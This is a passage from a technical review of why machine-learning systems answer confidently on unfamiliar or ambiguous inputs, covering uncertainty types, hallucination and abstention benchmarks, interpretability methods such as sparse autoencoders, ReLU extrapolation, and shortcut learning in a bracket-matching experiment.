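# Why machine-learning systems become confused on unfamiliar inputs: mechanistic explanations and how far they have got

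## Unfamiliar inputs, confusion and mechanistic explanation

Machine-learning systems often give wrong answers, with no sign of doubt, to inputs that differ from their training data or that have more than one reading. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model Anthropic released in October 2024, continue the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the formatting that marks a conversation between a user and an assistant. The model continued with "pickleball", although nothing in the prompt pointed to that sport and the model had no reliable information about anyone of that name. When the researchers put the question in chat format, the model apologised and replied that it could not find a sports figure called Michael Batkin.

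Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour. Researchers try to explain errors like the pickleball answer by finding the representations and computations that cause them.

### Unfamiliar and ambiguous inputs

An in-distribution input comes from the same source as the training data. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input differs from the training data in a way that matters to the model. Every new input differs somehow, but a new photograph of a cat is usually no trouble for a classifier trained on thousands of others. An ambiguous input supports two or more readings, so it doesn't justify a single answer. While writing AA-Omniscience, a test of 6,000 factual questions, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) had to narrow the ambiguous question "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" to a Privy Council case from 2020.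 The original wording is ordinary, so an input can be ambiguous without being OOD.

Unfamiliarity and ambiguity also leave a model uncertain for different reasons. More data can reduce epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge, but not aleatoric uncertainty, which lies in the input or in the process that generates the data. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) illustrates aleatoric uncertainty with a fair coin, for which no amount of training improves on a prediction of 50%. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) also counts ambiguous phrases as a source of aleatoric uncertainty. Its example of epistemic uncertainty is a model trained mainly on English that is then given text in a language with little written material.

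The line between them is less firm than these examples suggest. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, imagine a learner that has narrowed a yes-or-no outcome down to two hypotheses, always yes or always no. Its epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if the term means disagreement among the remaining hypotheses, but close to its minimum if it means the number of hypotheses left. They also point out that uncertainty about an underspecified question is no longer irreducible once the model can ask the user what the question meant. The distinction is still useful for choosing a remedy. A biography of Michael Batkin in the training data might have prevented the pickleball answer, but no amount of legal text would show which contract case the questioner had in mind.

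The term "out-of-distribution" (OOD) is hard to apply to a model whose training data cover much of the internet. When the training set is small and curated, an experimenter can make OOD images by adding something the set lacks. The benchmark ImageNet-C does this by adding blur, noise and similar corruptions to pictures from ImageNet, a standard photograph collection. But Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, easily found the same corruptions in LAION-400M, a collection scraped from the web. A model trained on such a collection may do well on ImageNet-C because its training data included blurred pictures. Li and colleagues therefore designed six highly artificial distortions, one of which rebuilds a picture out of small tiles that are themselves other pictures. By a standard measure of distance between image collections, the new images are about 70 from LAION, and those in ImageNet-C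 are about 40. The new images are therefore more OOD, but the measure has no threshold above which images count as OOD, and it depends on the network that supplies the features for the comparison.

Text presents the same difficulty, and *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) describes the boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs as blurry for language models in general. A question with new wording may still match one in the training data. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the public training data of the language model Olmo 3 for items that pose the same task as a benchmark question in different words. They found at least one for 76% of the competition programming problems in CodeForces and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. No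 single standard filter they tried removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates. When a developer keeps the training data secret, outsiders can only guess whether a given input is OOD.

One way round this is to train a model from scratch on data with a known gap. *At the Edge of Understanding* (Suresh, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) used TinyStories, a collection of simple stories generated by GPT-4. The stories should contain essentially no typing errors, so a misspelt word is OOD for a model trained only on them. However, the model has only 25 million parameters, and its behaviour may not carry over to large models.

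### Three separate failures

A model is confused when it gives an answer that the input does not support, either confidently or instead of admitting uncertainty. This covers three failures that can occur separately. The answer can be wrong, the model's confidence (the probability it assigns to the answer) can be too high, and the model can fail to abstain (decline to answer) when it lacks the information. Fluent output that is false or that the input does not support is usually called hallucination, a term that tends to obscure the differences between these failures.

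A model can give a wrong answer with appropriate confidence. It is calibrated if its answers are right about as often as its probabilities imply, so about 30% of the answers to which it gives a 70% probability should be wrong. If Haiku had spread its probability evenly over twenty sports, its 5% for pickleball might have been sensible, and its only failure would have been to name a sport at all.

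Jackson and colleagues told 36 models to answer only if confident, then measured accuracy and hallucination rate separately. The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answered incorrectly, rather than partially or not at all, out of those it did not get fully right. In the November 2025 tests, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting tied for the best accuracy, at 39%, but had a hallucination rate of 81%. Claude 4.5 Haiku was much less accurate, at 16%, but its hallucination rate was 26%. Per hundred questions, GPT-5 gave about 49 incorrect answers and Claude 4.5 Haiku about 22.

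Training that improves one ability can also weaken another. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested 20 models on questions with unknown answers, missing details or false premises. Fine-tuning for reasoning, which makes models better at solving problems, made them 24% worse on average at abstaining, or declining to answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that abstention followed the model's confidence. Once the analysis had taken confidence into account, information about whether the answer was correct predicted abstention no better than chance. If that holds generally, a model that is confident in a wrong answer will give it rather than abstain.

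### From an input to an answer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers. Successive layers transform these vectors. The numbers at every stage are the network's activations. At the end the network computes a raw score, or logit, for each possible next token, and a function called softmax turns the logits s into probabilities p:

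pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. Logits of 12, 11 and 10 give the same probabilities, because only the differences between logits matter. The probabilities must also add up to 100%, so an image classifier with 16 categories will divide the whole 100% among them even for a picture of static. A language model can abstain in words, but when it is asked which sport someone plays, the first token of "I apologize" shares the 100% with the names of sports.

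Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes single neurons poor units for describing a model's internal computation, so researchers look for features instead. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature as a geometric structure in the activations that both predicts a concept and causally affects its expression. In practice, the structure is usually a direction, and the feature is strong when the activation vector extends far along it. Haiku, for instance, has features that are active when Texas is relevant.

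In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. Take a layer with two dimensions and three features, A, B and C, whose directions lie 120 degrees apart. When only A is active, at strength 1, a reading along A gives 1 and readings along B and C give −0.5, which the network can discard by setting negative values to zero. When A and B are both active at strength 1, each reads only 0.5. The method works as long as the features rarely occur together, but an input that combines them unusually distorts the readings. Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues note that neurons with several meanings can arise even in networks with enough neurons for all their features.

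In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each token has a running vector called the residual stream. Each layer adds to this vector, h, the output of an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and then the output of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately:

h′ = h + Attention(h), then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

The final vector is therefore the starting vector plus everything the layers have added. An early layer might add a component for Texas to the vector for "Dallas", and later layers could then use that component.

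A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to pull overlapping features apart. It converts an activation vector x into a much longer list of codes z, most of them zero, and rebuilds the vector from the codes:

z = ReLU(Wx + b), x̂ = Dz

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each column of D is one direction in the SAE's dictionary of features, and the matching code gives the amount of it to add. For their TinyStories model, Suresh and colleagues used 4,096 codes for vectors of 512 numbers. Training minimises the loss

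L = ‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The left term is the squared reconstruction error, and the right term is the sum of the codes multiplied by a constant λ. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. Penalising the number of active codes would be more direct, but that number changes in jumps, so it provides no gradient to train on. Researchers usually fix the columns of D at unit length. Otherwise the SAE could lower the loss by shrinking its codes and lengthening the columns to match, without making the codes any sparser.

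In the two-dimensional example, let the rows of W and the columns of D be the directions A, B and C, with b at zero. When A alone is active, the codes are 1, 0 and 0, and the SAE's reconstruction is exact. When A and B are active together, the codes are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the reconstruction is half as long as it should be. Suresh and colleagues use this kind of reconstruction error, together with the number of active codes, as a sign that an input is OOD. However, the SAE, like the model, learned from ordinary inputs, so some of the error may reflect the SAE's limits rather than the model's.

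A circuit is a set of connected parts of a network that together carry out one computation. Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues used a relative of the SAE with 30 million features to trace a path from features for Dallas to features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to raise the logit for Austin. They also found a more direct connection from Dallas to Austin that operates in parallel. They estimate that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published come from that quarter.

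### What probing, ablation and steering can show

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from activations, for example whether a name belongs to a famous person. If it works on new examples, the activations carry that information in an accessible form, but the network may not use it. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues therefore warn in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that probes detect correlations, not causal variables.

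Ablation removes or neutralises a part of the network. If a behaviour disappears, the part was necessary for it on the inputs in question. Lindsey and colleagues went a little further and pushed features below zero. Suppressing the Dallas features made Haiku name other state capitals, and suppressing the features that promote naming a capital made it output something that was not a capital. These results are informative because each intervention changed the part of the answer that the proposed circuit predicted, whereas damage almost anywhere in a network can spoil an answer. A lack of effect is harder to interpret, since other parts of the network can compensate.

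Steering adds a feature's direction to the activations. If a behaviour then appears, the feature is sufficient to cause it in that context and at that strength. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and switched on California features that they had found in a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered Sacramento. An effect that needs far more activation than the network ever produces on its own is weak evidence about how the network normally works.

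### Statistical and mechanistic explanations

"The test data differ from the training data" is a statistical explanation of an error, and such explanations can be quite exact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) turn a language model into a classifier of valid and false statements by checking whether the probability it gives a statement exceeds a threshold. They prove that the model's rate of false output is at least twice this classifier's error rate, minus correction terms that are small in typical cases. Some facts, such as birthdays, have no pattern to learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, a model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays after its first stage of training. They argue that later training does not eliminate these errors because most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong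 answer and so reward guessing.

The proof applies to any network architecture, so it cannot identify the features that led the network to answer "pickleball" or explain why chat formatting made the same network abstain. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the abstention to a circuit that refuses to answer unless features for a familiar name suppress it. This kind of explanation names parts of the network and lets researchers predict the effect of altering them. Sharkey and colleagues use a stricter standard. They count a network as understood when people can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals.

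### Candidate causes

Researchers have proposed several mechanisms for confusion, and a single error may involve more than one. The simplest is extrapolation, in which a network fits its data well within some range but behaves arbitrarily outside it. A shortcut is a rule that works on the training data but is not the intended rule, and it causes errors only on inputs where the two give different answers. Feature interference occurs when directions in superposition disturb one another, as A and B do in the example above. Noise or misspelling can activate spurious features, which correspond to nothing in the input. Sometimes a representation is missing because training never gave the network a usable vector for a rare word or symbol. An ambiguous input can activate features for competing readings, and the output may reflect only one of them. Recognition or abstention can also fail, for instance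 when a familiar name suppresses a refusal even though the model lacks the fact the user wants.

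## Networks queried far from their training data

Extrapolation is easiest to study in small networks, because a researcher can calculate from the weights what the network will do at any distance from its training data. Take a network with one input, x, and one hidden layer of ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero:

f(x) = c + Σᵢ aᵢ ReLU(wᵢx + bᵢ)

Training sets the weights aᵢ and wᵢ and the biases bᵢ and c, which are constants that the network adds whatever the input. Each unit switches on or off at a single value of x, −bᵢ/wᵢ, and contributes a straight line when it is on and nothing when it is off. Between two neighbouring switching points the same units stay on, so the output is a sum of straight lines, which is also a straight line. A network with twelve hidden units can therefore have at most thirteen straight pieces. No unit switches beyond the last switching point,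 so the final piece continues forever.

### The last straight piece

Suppose such a network learns x² from examples between −3 and 3. Its last switching point is at 2.5, and its final piece meets the curve at 2.5 and 3, so that piece has a slope of (9 − 6.25)/0.5 = 5.5. Between 2.5 and 3, it stays within about 0.06 of the true curve. At x = 10, the network gives 9 + 5.5 × 7 = 47.5 instead of 100. At x = 100, it gives 542.5 instead of 10,000. The network uses the same units and weights at 10 as at 2.9, so nothing in the calculation shows that the result is unreliable.

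More data inside the range would hardly help. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) fitted x² on this range with small ReLU networks of fixed width. Raising the number of training points from 5 to 150 cut the error within the range from 0.399 to 0.052, but the number of switching points in use rose only from 10 to 12. The extra data had mostly moved the switching points to better places. In the example, better placement could at best bring the final slope close to 6, the slope of the curve at 3, which would make the answer at x = 10 about 51.

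When a network has many inputs, the straight pieces become flat-sided regions, and the network applies a single linear formula within each. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that a straight path leading away from the origin eventually enters one region and stays there. Each region is convex, meaning that it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points, so a straight path that leaves a region can't return to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the path must eventually stop entering new ones.

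This argument doesn't show where the final region begins, and in principle it could be far from the training data. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that in practice it begins almost at the edge of the data. They trained ReLU networks on several curved functions and fitted straight lines to the predictions outside the training range, and the lines always accounted for more than 99% of the variation. They also proved that, for extremely wide two-layer networks trained in very small steps, the slope approaches a constant at a rate inversely proportional to the distance. Kim (2025), in *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel*, derives an exception in this idealised setting, where extrapolation is quadratic for unfamiliar points very close to the origin.

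A straight continuation is correct if the target is also straight. Xu and colleagues' networks extrapolated linear functions well when the training data covered every direction from the origin. Errors were much larger when one input was constant throughout training or some inputs had only one sign. Rocha and colleagues give the example of |x|, which has a single corner at zero. A ReLU network trained on a range that includes the corner extrapolates with almost no error. The same kind of network can represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but it won't continue the pattern if the training data cover only three of them, because those data contain no information about where the other corners are.

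Networks with other activation functions fail differently. *A Critical Assessment of PINNs and Operator Learning for Geotechnical Engineering* (2025) compares three networks fitted to two years of data on the ground settling under a load. All three fitted those years to within about 2 to 3 mm. Over ten years, the ReLU network had a typical error of 104 mm because it predicted steady sinking, while the real process slows down. The networks built from tanh and sigmoid units, which level off at both ends, had a typical error of 32 mm because their predictions levelled off too early.

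However, a network can diverge on both sides even when each of its units levels off on one. GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in transformers, is flat on one side and rises on the other. Rocha and colleagues trained a GELU network with 64 hidden units on x² and found that it diverged on both sides. The 34 units with positive input weights rise or fall without limit to the right, and the 30 with negative ones do so to the left. Adding up the products aᵢwᵢ in each group gave slopes of 5.50 and −5.93, which matched the slopes measured at x = 200 and x = −200. The network's outputs there were about 1,100 and 1,180, while the right answer is 40,000. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 15 networks of various widths, 14 diverged on both sides. The exception had only positive input weights and levelled off on the left, as the same calculation predicts. Few explanations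 of errors in larger networks come close to predicting both the size of the error and the exceptions from the weights.

### Confidence that grows with distance

A classifier built from ReLU units has the same straight pieces, but its outputs are logits, and softmax turns differences between logits into confidence. Let x be an input and α a number that scales it up. Once αx has reached the final region in its direction, the gap between the logits of classes k and l is

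gap = α(vₖ − vₗ)·x + (aₖ − aₗ)

where vₖ and vₗ are the weights for the two classes in that region, and aₖ and aₗ are constants. The gap changes in proportion to α, so the class that gains fastest eventually leads all the others by as much as one likes. Hein and colleagues' theorem, which they presented at a conference in 2019, states that for almost every direction the confidence in some class approaches 100% as α grows. The only condition is that no two classes have identical weights in the regions concerned, and it is hard to see how ordinary training would violate it.

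With two classes, the confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−gap)), where the gap is the difference between the two classes' logits. A gap of 0.5 gives 62%, little better than a guess. Ignoring the biases, multiplying the input by ten raises the gap to 5 and the confidence to 99.3%. The larger input contains no new evidence for the winning class, because its values are in the same proportions as before.

Adjusting the confidence afterwards doesn't solve the problem. A common correction divides all the logits by a constant, but scaling up the input by the same factor cancels this out. Rejecting predictions below a confidence threshold also fails, because the confidence of these predictions exceeds any threshold one might choose.

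Hein and colleagues checked the theorem on image classifiers by scaling up random noise until the classifier was 99.9% confident. The median factor needed was 1.5 for a classifier trained on handwritten digits (MNIST), 8.1 for one trained on small photographs in ten categories (CIFAR-10), and 28.1 for one trained on photographs of house numbers. They also trained classifiers to give low confidence on noise, including noise altered to raise their confidence. This lowered the CIFAR-10 classifier's average confidence on ordinary noise from about 83% to 10%, an even split across the ten categories, but scaling the noise by a median factor of 45 still made it 99.9% confident.

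Most of these scaled inputs aren't images, because their pixel values lie outside the permitted range. The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, so, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't directly apply to pictures. In their measurements on real pictures, the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier had an average confidence of 95% on new pictures from its own categories, 80% on house numbers and 74% on classrooms. The last two figures are much too high for pictures that belong to none of the ten categories. Still, the classifier was less confident about unfamiliar pictures than about familiar ones, which the theorem gives no reason to expect.

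### Drift towards a constant answer

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, proposed that the fall in confidence belongs to a more general pattern. As inputs with many dimensions, such as images, become more unfamiliar, the network's outputs tend to approach a single fixed answer. This is often close to the best answer the network could give without looking at the input at all, which they call the optimal constant solution. For training labels y₁ to y_N and a loss L, it is the constant c that minimises

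(1/N) Σᵢ L(c, yᵢ)

With squared error, L = Σᵢ(c − yᵢ)², the best constant c is the average label, because the derivative 2Σᵢ(c − yᵢ) is zero there. For x² with training points spread evenly between −3 and 3, the average is 3. At x = 10, a network that fell back on this constant would output 3, while the straight-line network outputs 47.5. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, the best constant gives each class a probability equal to its share of the training labels, which is 10% each for ten equally common classes. If 95% of the training labels were "healthy", a medical classifier that fell back on its constant would label an unrecognisable scan healthy with 95% confidence.

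Kang and colleagues tested the idea on eight image and text datasets. Some of the shifts between training and test data were synthetic, such as noise added to CIFAR-10 or blur added to photographs of faces. The natural shifts were from photographs to sketches, from product pictures to clip art, from skin lesions of patients in one country to those of patients in another, and from product reviews by one group of users to reviews by others. To measure unfamiliarity, they trained a separate classifier to distinguish the test data from the training data. Its score runs from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect separation). Across the datasets and three losses, the networks' outputs tended to be closer to the optimal constant when this score was higher.

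The evidence supports a tendency, but it has some weaknesses. Kang and colleagues note that the score measures how easily two datasets can be told apart, so a selection of ordinary training images that all share one feature would score highly without being difficult. They also kept only the product reviews that the network had misclassified, to strengthen the shift. That choice probably favoured the hypothesis, since networks tend to make less confident predictions when they are wrong.

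Their explanation is that each layer's weights in a trained network respond strongly to a small number of directions, the ones in which the activations of training inputs usually lie. The activations of an unfamiliar input lie partly in other directions, so the layer passes on less of them. In a simplified example, a layer responds only to the first of two numbers. A training input produces the activations (5, 0), and the layer passes on 5. An unfamiliar input produces (3, 4), which has the same length, but the layer passes on only 3. If three layers in a row each pass on 60% of what they receive, 5 shrinks to about 1.1. If these numbers are the gap between two logits, confidence falls from 99.3% to 75%.

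As the signal shrinks, the contribution of the biases remains, because it doesn't depend on the input. The biases alone produce something close to the optimal constant. *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024) suggests why. In its experiments, networks learned the average output early in training, before they learned to use the details of the input, and the bias terms drove this early learning.

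In networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, Kang and colleagues found that activations in the later layers shrank as they rotated the digits further or added more noise to the photographs. The share of the activations that lay in the weights' strongest directions also fell. When they replaced the activations at a late layer with zeros, so that only the biases contributed, the output was close to the optimal constant. The shrinkage also appeared in a larger network trained on ImageNet. Networks that predicted both a value and its uncertainty gave a larger uncertainty for unfamiliar inputs, as the optimal constant requires, which rules out the simpler explanation that outputs merely shrink towards zero.

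The exceptions are some of the best evidence for the mechanism. Adversarial perturbations, small changes to an image designed to cause an error, moved a digit classifier's outputs away from the optimal constant. Speckled noise on photographs of faces had the same effect on another network, making it overestimate people's ages, perhaps because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. In both cases the activations grew instead of shrinking, so their size, unlike the unfamiliarity score, predicted whether the outputs would move toward or away from that constant. A more direct test would be to scale an unfamiliar input's activations back up to their usual size and see whether the network's confidence returns.

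If a network falls back on a default, its designers can try to make that default cautious. Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict the reward for each possible reply to a CIFAR-10 image: 1 for the right category, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Always naming the same one of the ten categories earns an average of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, so abstaining is the best single reply to give to every image. As the images became more unfamiliar, the network abstained more often. An ordinary classifier under the same rules almost never abstained, because abstaining was never the right answer in its training data. Finetuning on unfamiliar examples can similarly set a language model's default reply.

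### Missing familiar features

Smaller activations could mean that a classifier has detected something new, or only that it has failed to find what it usually finds. Dietterich and Guyer argued for the latter in 2022 and called it the familiarity hypothesis. It concerns a simple and surprisingly effective test for novel objects, which treats an image as novel if even its largest logit is low. The logit for class k is a weighted sum of the network's final features:

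logitₖ = Σⱼ wₖⱼzⱼ

where zⱼ is the strength of feature j and wₖⱼ is its weight for the class. If a network that distinguishes cats from dogs receives a picture of a lorry, its features for fur, ears and muzzles stay weak, and so do both logits. The network needs no feature for lorries or for novelty to produce this result.

Dietterich and Guyer trained a classifier on six of the ten CIFAR-10 categories. Pictures from those six activated about ten features above a certain threshold on average, and pictures from the other four activated about six. In another experiment, they trained a classifier on eight kinds of object and tested it on seven others. To find the features that respond to an object rather than its background, they blurred the objects in familiar pictures and recorded which activations changed. The lowest top logit for any novel picture was about 7.5 below the average for familiar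 pictures, and features that normally respond to the object and support the class accounted for 6.2 of the difference. That picture was the most extreme of 857, but the same features accounted for nearly all the variation in the novelty score across the set.

The researchers also tested three predictions of the hypothesis. If low logits reflect missing features, hiding part of a familiar object should make it look novel. A novel picture had a lower top logit than a familiar one in 67% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Blurring the familiar objects lowered this to 54%. They also predicted that training on additional categories would help, by giving the network more specific features that novel objects fail to activate. Adding 80 categories to the original 10 raised the figure from 76% to 89%. Finally, they predicted that the largest logit would outperform a standard measure of distance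 from the training data, because the distance measure also counts features that are irrelevant to the class. It did, by 88% to 60% on CIFAR-10, but this is weaker support, since a distance measure can do badly for other reasons.

A detector that looks for missing features will predictably miss some novel objects. If a picture contains both a familiar and a novel object, the familiar one will activate the familiar features and the detector will miss the novel one. It will also miss a novel object that resembles a familiar one. The cat-and-dog classifier would probably be confident that a fox is a dog, because a fox has most of the features of a dog. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* calls this the "familiarity trap". In Dietterich and Guyer's data, the novel pictures that looked least novel activated the familiar features more strongly than the average familiar picture did.

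The familiarity hypothesis therefore fits well with Kang and colleagues' mechanism and shows where to expect that mechanism to fail. An unfamiliar input lowers a classifier's confidence only if it lacks features that the classifier relies on. An input that has those features, or others resembling them, can produce a confident error at any distance from the training data.

### When networks diverge and when they fall back on a default

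Rocha and colleagues try to reconcile the two lines of research by identifying when each applies. In their account, outputs diverge when a network predicts an unrestricted number from a few inputs and doesn't normalise its activations. Outputs tend towards a constant when softmax or normalisation limits the network's outputs or activations, or when the input has many dimensions and an unfamiliar one leaves the output dependent almost entirely on the biases. They add that the constant may be the more dangerous failure, because people are less likely to suspect a plausible average than an absurdly large number.

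The distinction is useful, but limiting an output doesn't ensure that it settles at a constant, cautious value. Softmax keeps every probability between 0 and 100%, yet Hein and colleagues' theorem is about networks whose softmax outputs approach 100%. Rocha and colleagues' own sigmoid network levelled off near 20 on one side of the training range and 23 on the other, far from 3, the average of x² over the training range.

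The number of dimensions matters because it determines how an input can be unfamiliar. A linear model, f(x) = w·x + c, shows this. If training starts from w = 0, every step of gradient descent adds some multiple of the training inputs to w, so w ends up as a weighted sum of them. Multiplying a training input by ten also multiplies w·x by ten, which moves the output far from anything in the data. An input at right angles to all the training inputs has w·x = 0, so the model outputs c. If the training inputs average zero and the loss is squared error, c is the average label, which is the optimal constant prediction.

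When a model has a single input variable, inputs can move away from the training data along only one line, and the model's output can only diverge. With a thousand dimensions, inputs can be unfamiliar in many more directions, including ones a layer barely responds to. If a layer responds to only 10 of 1,000 directions, a randomly oriented activation vector will on average have 1% of its squared length in those 10, so the part the layer responds to is about a tenth as long as the whole vector. Real unfamiliar images share edges, colours and textures with familiar ones, so their activations should shrink much less than this. That may be why the CIFAR-10 classifier's confidence in pictures of classrooms fell only to 74%.

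A formula related to the one for linear models holds for some deep networks. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) shows that a trained network's expected output is approximately its output before training plus a weighted sum of corrections, one for each training example. Each correction's weight depends on how similar the new input is to that training example. Two inputs are similar if changing the network's parameters would change its outputs for both in similar ways. The proof requires smooth activation functions and so excludes ReLU.

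Normalisation has a clearer effect on divergence. Layer normalisation shifts and rescales a set of activations so that they have a standard average and spread. If every activation is ten times larger, the rescaling cancels the factor of ten. In the two-class example, normalising the activations before computing the logits would keep the gap at 0.5 and the confidence at 62%. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, prove that one such layer anywhere in an infinitely wide, fully connected network keeps the expected output within a limit at any distance from the training data. Without one, the output grows without limit for some training sets. In experiments with ordinary networks of two 128-unit layers, the outputs of those without normalisation continued the local trend at the edge of the data, while the outputs of those with it quickly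 levelled off.

This is the main update to the 2018 work of Hein and colleagues, who concluded that only a different architecture could solve the problem. Layer normalisation is such a change, and transformers already include it. However, the guarantee depends on the training process. Ziomek and colleagues also show that a normalised network can have weights that fit the training data perfectly and still give unbounded outputs elsewhere. The limit on the logits may also be too high to prevent overconfidence, since a gap of 5 between the logits of two classes already gives 99.3% confidence.

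The drift towards a constant doesn't seem to require normalisation. Kang and colleagues trained otherwise identical networks without normalisation, with layer normalisation and with batch normalisation, which rescales activations across a group of inputs. They found similar shrinkage in all three on rotated digits and noisy photographs. For inputs within a fixed range, such as images, the direction of the activations probably matters more than whether the network normalises them.

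A recent method for detecting harmful shifts in tabular data relies on a similar fall in confidence. It works on tabular foundation models, which take a table of labelled and unlabelled rows and predict the missing labels without further training. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) briefly finetune such a model to contradict its own predictions for the new rows while staying accurate on familiar ones. They argue that these two goals conflict less when the new rows are unfamiliar, because the model's original predictions for them had low confidence. Their theorem covers only very distant data, and its condition failed on all ten benchmarks for which they estimated it, but they measured the weaker conflict that the proof relies on in nine of the ten.

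Unlimited growth probably doesn't explain errors in language models. Their inputs are sequences of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which a user can't scale up as Hein and colleagues scaled up noise, and the models' layers normalise the activations. A drift towards a default is more plausible, but it doesn't obviously account for Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer about Michael Batkin. A model that had fallen back on the frequency of sports in its training data should have named a common one, such as football or baseball, rather than pickleball.

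## Transformers trained on a task that two rules fit

An input close to the training data can still cause an error. Several rules often fit the training data, and a network needs to learn only one of them. The rules give the same answer on most new inputs, so ordinary tests can't show which one the network has learned. On inputs where the rules give different answers, the network may give one that its designers consider wrong, although it is applying the same rule that worked in training.

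### Stars and moons

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The moons were also smaller. The network could therefore tell them apart by at least three rules, using shape, the number of white pixels or position. It did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but fell to chance when the researchers controlled for position. It had learned to use position instead of shape, which people would normally use.

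Relying on position was a shortcut, and Geirhos and colleagues point out that the network could not have learned from the training pictures which rule they intended. When several different solutions fit the data equally well, the situation is known as underspecification, a term associated with *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020).

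One proposal is that the network will learn the simpler solution, a tendency called simplicity bias. The experiments in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) used data in which one simple feature and several complex ones were each enough to classify every example. The trained networks still classified perfectly when the researchers scrambled the complex features, but their performance fell to about chance when the simple one was scrambled.

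However, what counts as simple depends on the network. The network trained on stars and moons had a separate weight for every pixel, which probably made position easy to use. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole picture, and Geirhos and colleagues note that this design would have ruled out the position shortcut.

### A task with two exact rules

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, turned this into an experiment with exact rules and a large number of networks. Each input is a string of round brackets, and the network must label it true or false. Let o(j) and c(j) be the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first j symbols of a string of length n. The equal-count rule labels a string true if

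o(n) = c(n)

The nested rule requires this too, but adds a condition:

o(j) ≥ c(j) for every j from 1 to n

Under the nested rule, no bracket may close before one has opened. The running total o(j) − c(j), which is the number of opening brackets minus closing brackets so far, goes 1, 2, 1, 0 for "(())" and −1, −2, −1, 0 for "))((". Both totals end at zero, so the equal-count rule accepts both strings, but the nested rule rejects "))((" because its total falls below zero.

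| String | Running total | Equal-count rule | Nested rule | Begins with "(" | Type of string |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | 1, 2, 1, 0 | true | true | yes | familiar |
| (()( | 1, 2, 1, 2 | false | false | yes | familiar |
| ))() | −1, −2, −1, −2 | false | false | no | familiar |
| ))(( | −1, −2, −1, 0 | true | false | no | unfamiliar |
|)( | 1, 0, −1, 0 | true | false | yes | unfamiliar |

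Half of the training strings satisfied both rules and the other half satisfied neither, so the labels fit both rules equally well. Each network trained on 200,000 different strings of up to 40 brackets, seeing each string five times. The researchers then tested it on 1,000 strings that have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but are not properly nested. A network that follows the equal-count rule should accept all of these, and one that follows the nested rule should reject them all. The test strings use the same two symbols as the training strings and have similar lengths, so only the arrangement of the brackets is unfamiliar.

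Li and colleagues trained 270 small transformers, varying the number of layers (one, two or three), the number of attention heads (the parallel units inside an attention block) and the strength of weight decay. Weight decay shrinks all the weights slightly at each training step, so unneeded weights tend to fade. For each of the 18 combinations of settings, they trained 15 models that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the training data. Every model correctly labelled at least 99% of new strings of the familiar kind.

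### Three clusters of behaviour

The models disagreed widely about the test strings. Sixty-six accepted every string, as the equal-count rule requires. Another 28 rejected at least 90% of the strings, which is close to the nested rule, although only three models followed that rule without exception. A third cluster of 18 models made nearly identical judgements. They accepted strings that began with "(" and rejected the rest, which were about 55% of the test strings.

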